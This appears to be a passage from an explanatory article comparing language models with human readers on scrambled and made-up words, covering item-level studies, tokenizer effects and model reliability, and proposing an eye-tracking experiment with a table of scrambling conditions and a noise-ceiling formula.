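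Yin and colleagues warn that a network can match human data by using information that only correlates with what people use. Many image networks, for example, recognise objects by texture, where people rely on shape. Interfering with a network is a stricter test. Yin and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Hannagan and colleagues, who removed the units that responded selectively to words from a convolutional network. This specifically impaired its reading, much as damage to the brain's visual word form area does in people. That study's result is for intact words, and the networks in both studies recognise single words from pictures, so neither study directly supports a claim about chatbots reading scrambled sentences.

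### Language models and people, item by item

Two 2026 studies compared language models with people on individual items, though neither used scrambled words. In *Evidence for systematic semantic structure in individual letters*, 688 English readers chose between made-up words that contrasted two letters, on qualities such as temperature. The language models' ratings predicted people's choices across 440 items. But each pair of letters appeared in two different pairs of made-up words, and the models only weakly predicted how people's choices differed between the two (a correlation of 0.27), so a model can match a broad human pattern and still miss much of the detail.

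Chen and colleagues' models did worse. When both options were pseudowords, the five models agreed with individual participants 48.5% to 58.8% of the time, and only one result was reliably above the 50% expected from guessing. Participants disagreed on most items, so even a program that always gave the more popular answer would have agreed with only about 70% of individual choices. An older program called fastText, which represents a string by its overlapping runs of letters, reached 66.3%. It may have had an advantage because the original experimenters had used it to choose the items. When the options were real words, the best language model reached 59.7% and fastText 58.1%.

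Tokenization is one possible reason for the difference. GPT-4o's tokenizer cuts *mesetta* into `mes` + `etta`, which isolates a real Italian ending, but it cuts *silargloipe* into `sil` + `arg` + `lo` + `ipe`, none of which is a useful clue to meaning. Chen and colleagues also suggest that most of the models had seen too little Italian. Only Minerva, which was trained with Italian as a primary language, beat chance when the options were pseudowords. Its lead narrowed and fell just short of statistical significance when the comparison included only items that all five models had answered properly.

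### An experiment that would decide the matter

None of these studies gave people and a large language model the same scrambled sentences. An experiment that did could use a few hundred target words of different lengths and frequencies, leaving out any that are anagrams of each other. Each word would appear after a sentence opening that strongly suggests it and after one that doesn't, in each of these forms:

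| Form | Example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | *problem* | Baseline |
| Neighbouring inner letters swapped | *probelm* | Mild scrambling |
| The same two letters replaced | *probadm* | Moving letters against replacing them |
| Distant inner letters swapped | *peoblrm* | The distance letters move |
| First two letters swapped | *rpoblem* | The start of the word |
| All inner letters shuffled | *plerbom* | Severe scrambling |
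| Intact but split (model only) | `pro` + `bl` + `em` | The effect of the tokenizer |

Each participant would see a given word only once, and the forms would rotate across participants. An eye tracker would record reading times, and a question that depends on the target word would test understanding. The model would get the same sentences, questions and instructions. The researchers could measure the model's difficulty by the surprisal of the words that follow the target. Those words are intact and have the same tokens in every condition, so the number of tokens in the scrambled word can't inflate the result directly. The researchers should measure people's reading times on the same words as well as on the target.

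Noise limits how well the two sets of results can agree:

`highest expected correlation = √(reliability of human data × reliability of model data)`

Reliability here is the correlation between two halves of the same kind of data, adjusted for the smaller size of each half. People's choices had reliabilities of 0.85 and 0.90 in Chen and colleagues' experiments. If a new experiment achieved 0.85 for people but only 0.6 for the model, the observed correlation between them would be only about 0.71, even if the underlying match were perfect. Models can be unreliable. In Chen and colleagues' tests, o4-mini gave the same answer in all three runs on only 16% to 32% of items, depending on the experiment and prompt, compared with the 25% expected from three coin tosses.

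The model should also predict human difficulty better than simpler predictions based on word frequency, the number of letters moved and how far they moved. Otherwise, a good correlation might mean only that more damage makes words harder for both people and models. Adding a byte-level model and one trained on about 100 million words would help show whether any mismatch with people comes from the tokenizer or from training on far more text than a person reads.

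Accuracy alone may also not show whether people rely more on context when words are scrambled. Suppose a helpful opening raises people's accuracy from 98% to 99% on intact words and from 60% to 85% on fully shuffled ones. The gain may be larger on shuffled words only because accuracy on intact words had almost no room to improve. The case for a shift towards context is much stronger if the opening also saves more reading time on shuffled words than on intact ones. Running the same test on the model would show whether it differs from people in this respect.

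If the same scrambled forms are harder for a model and for people, and context helps both more as the scrambling gets worse, it is reasonable to say that the model behaves like a human reader on this kind of text. If *plerbom* is as easy for the model as *probelm* but harder for people, the model handles scrambled words differently. Even a close match in behaviour could come from different processes, so researchers would then need to interfere with how both people and the model read. They could hide earlier words from people who have read past them, and block the model's attention to the same words. These interventions aren't exactly equivalent, because people may still remember what they have read.
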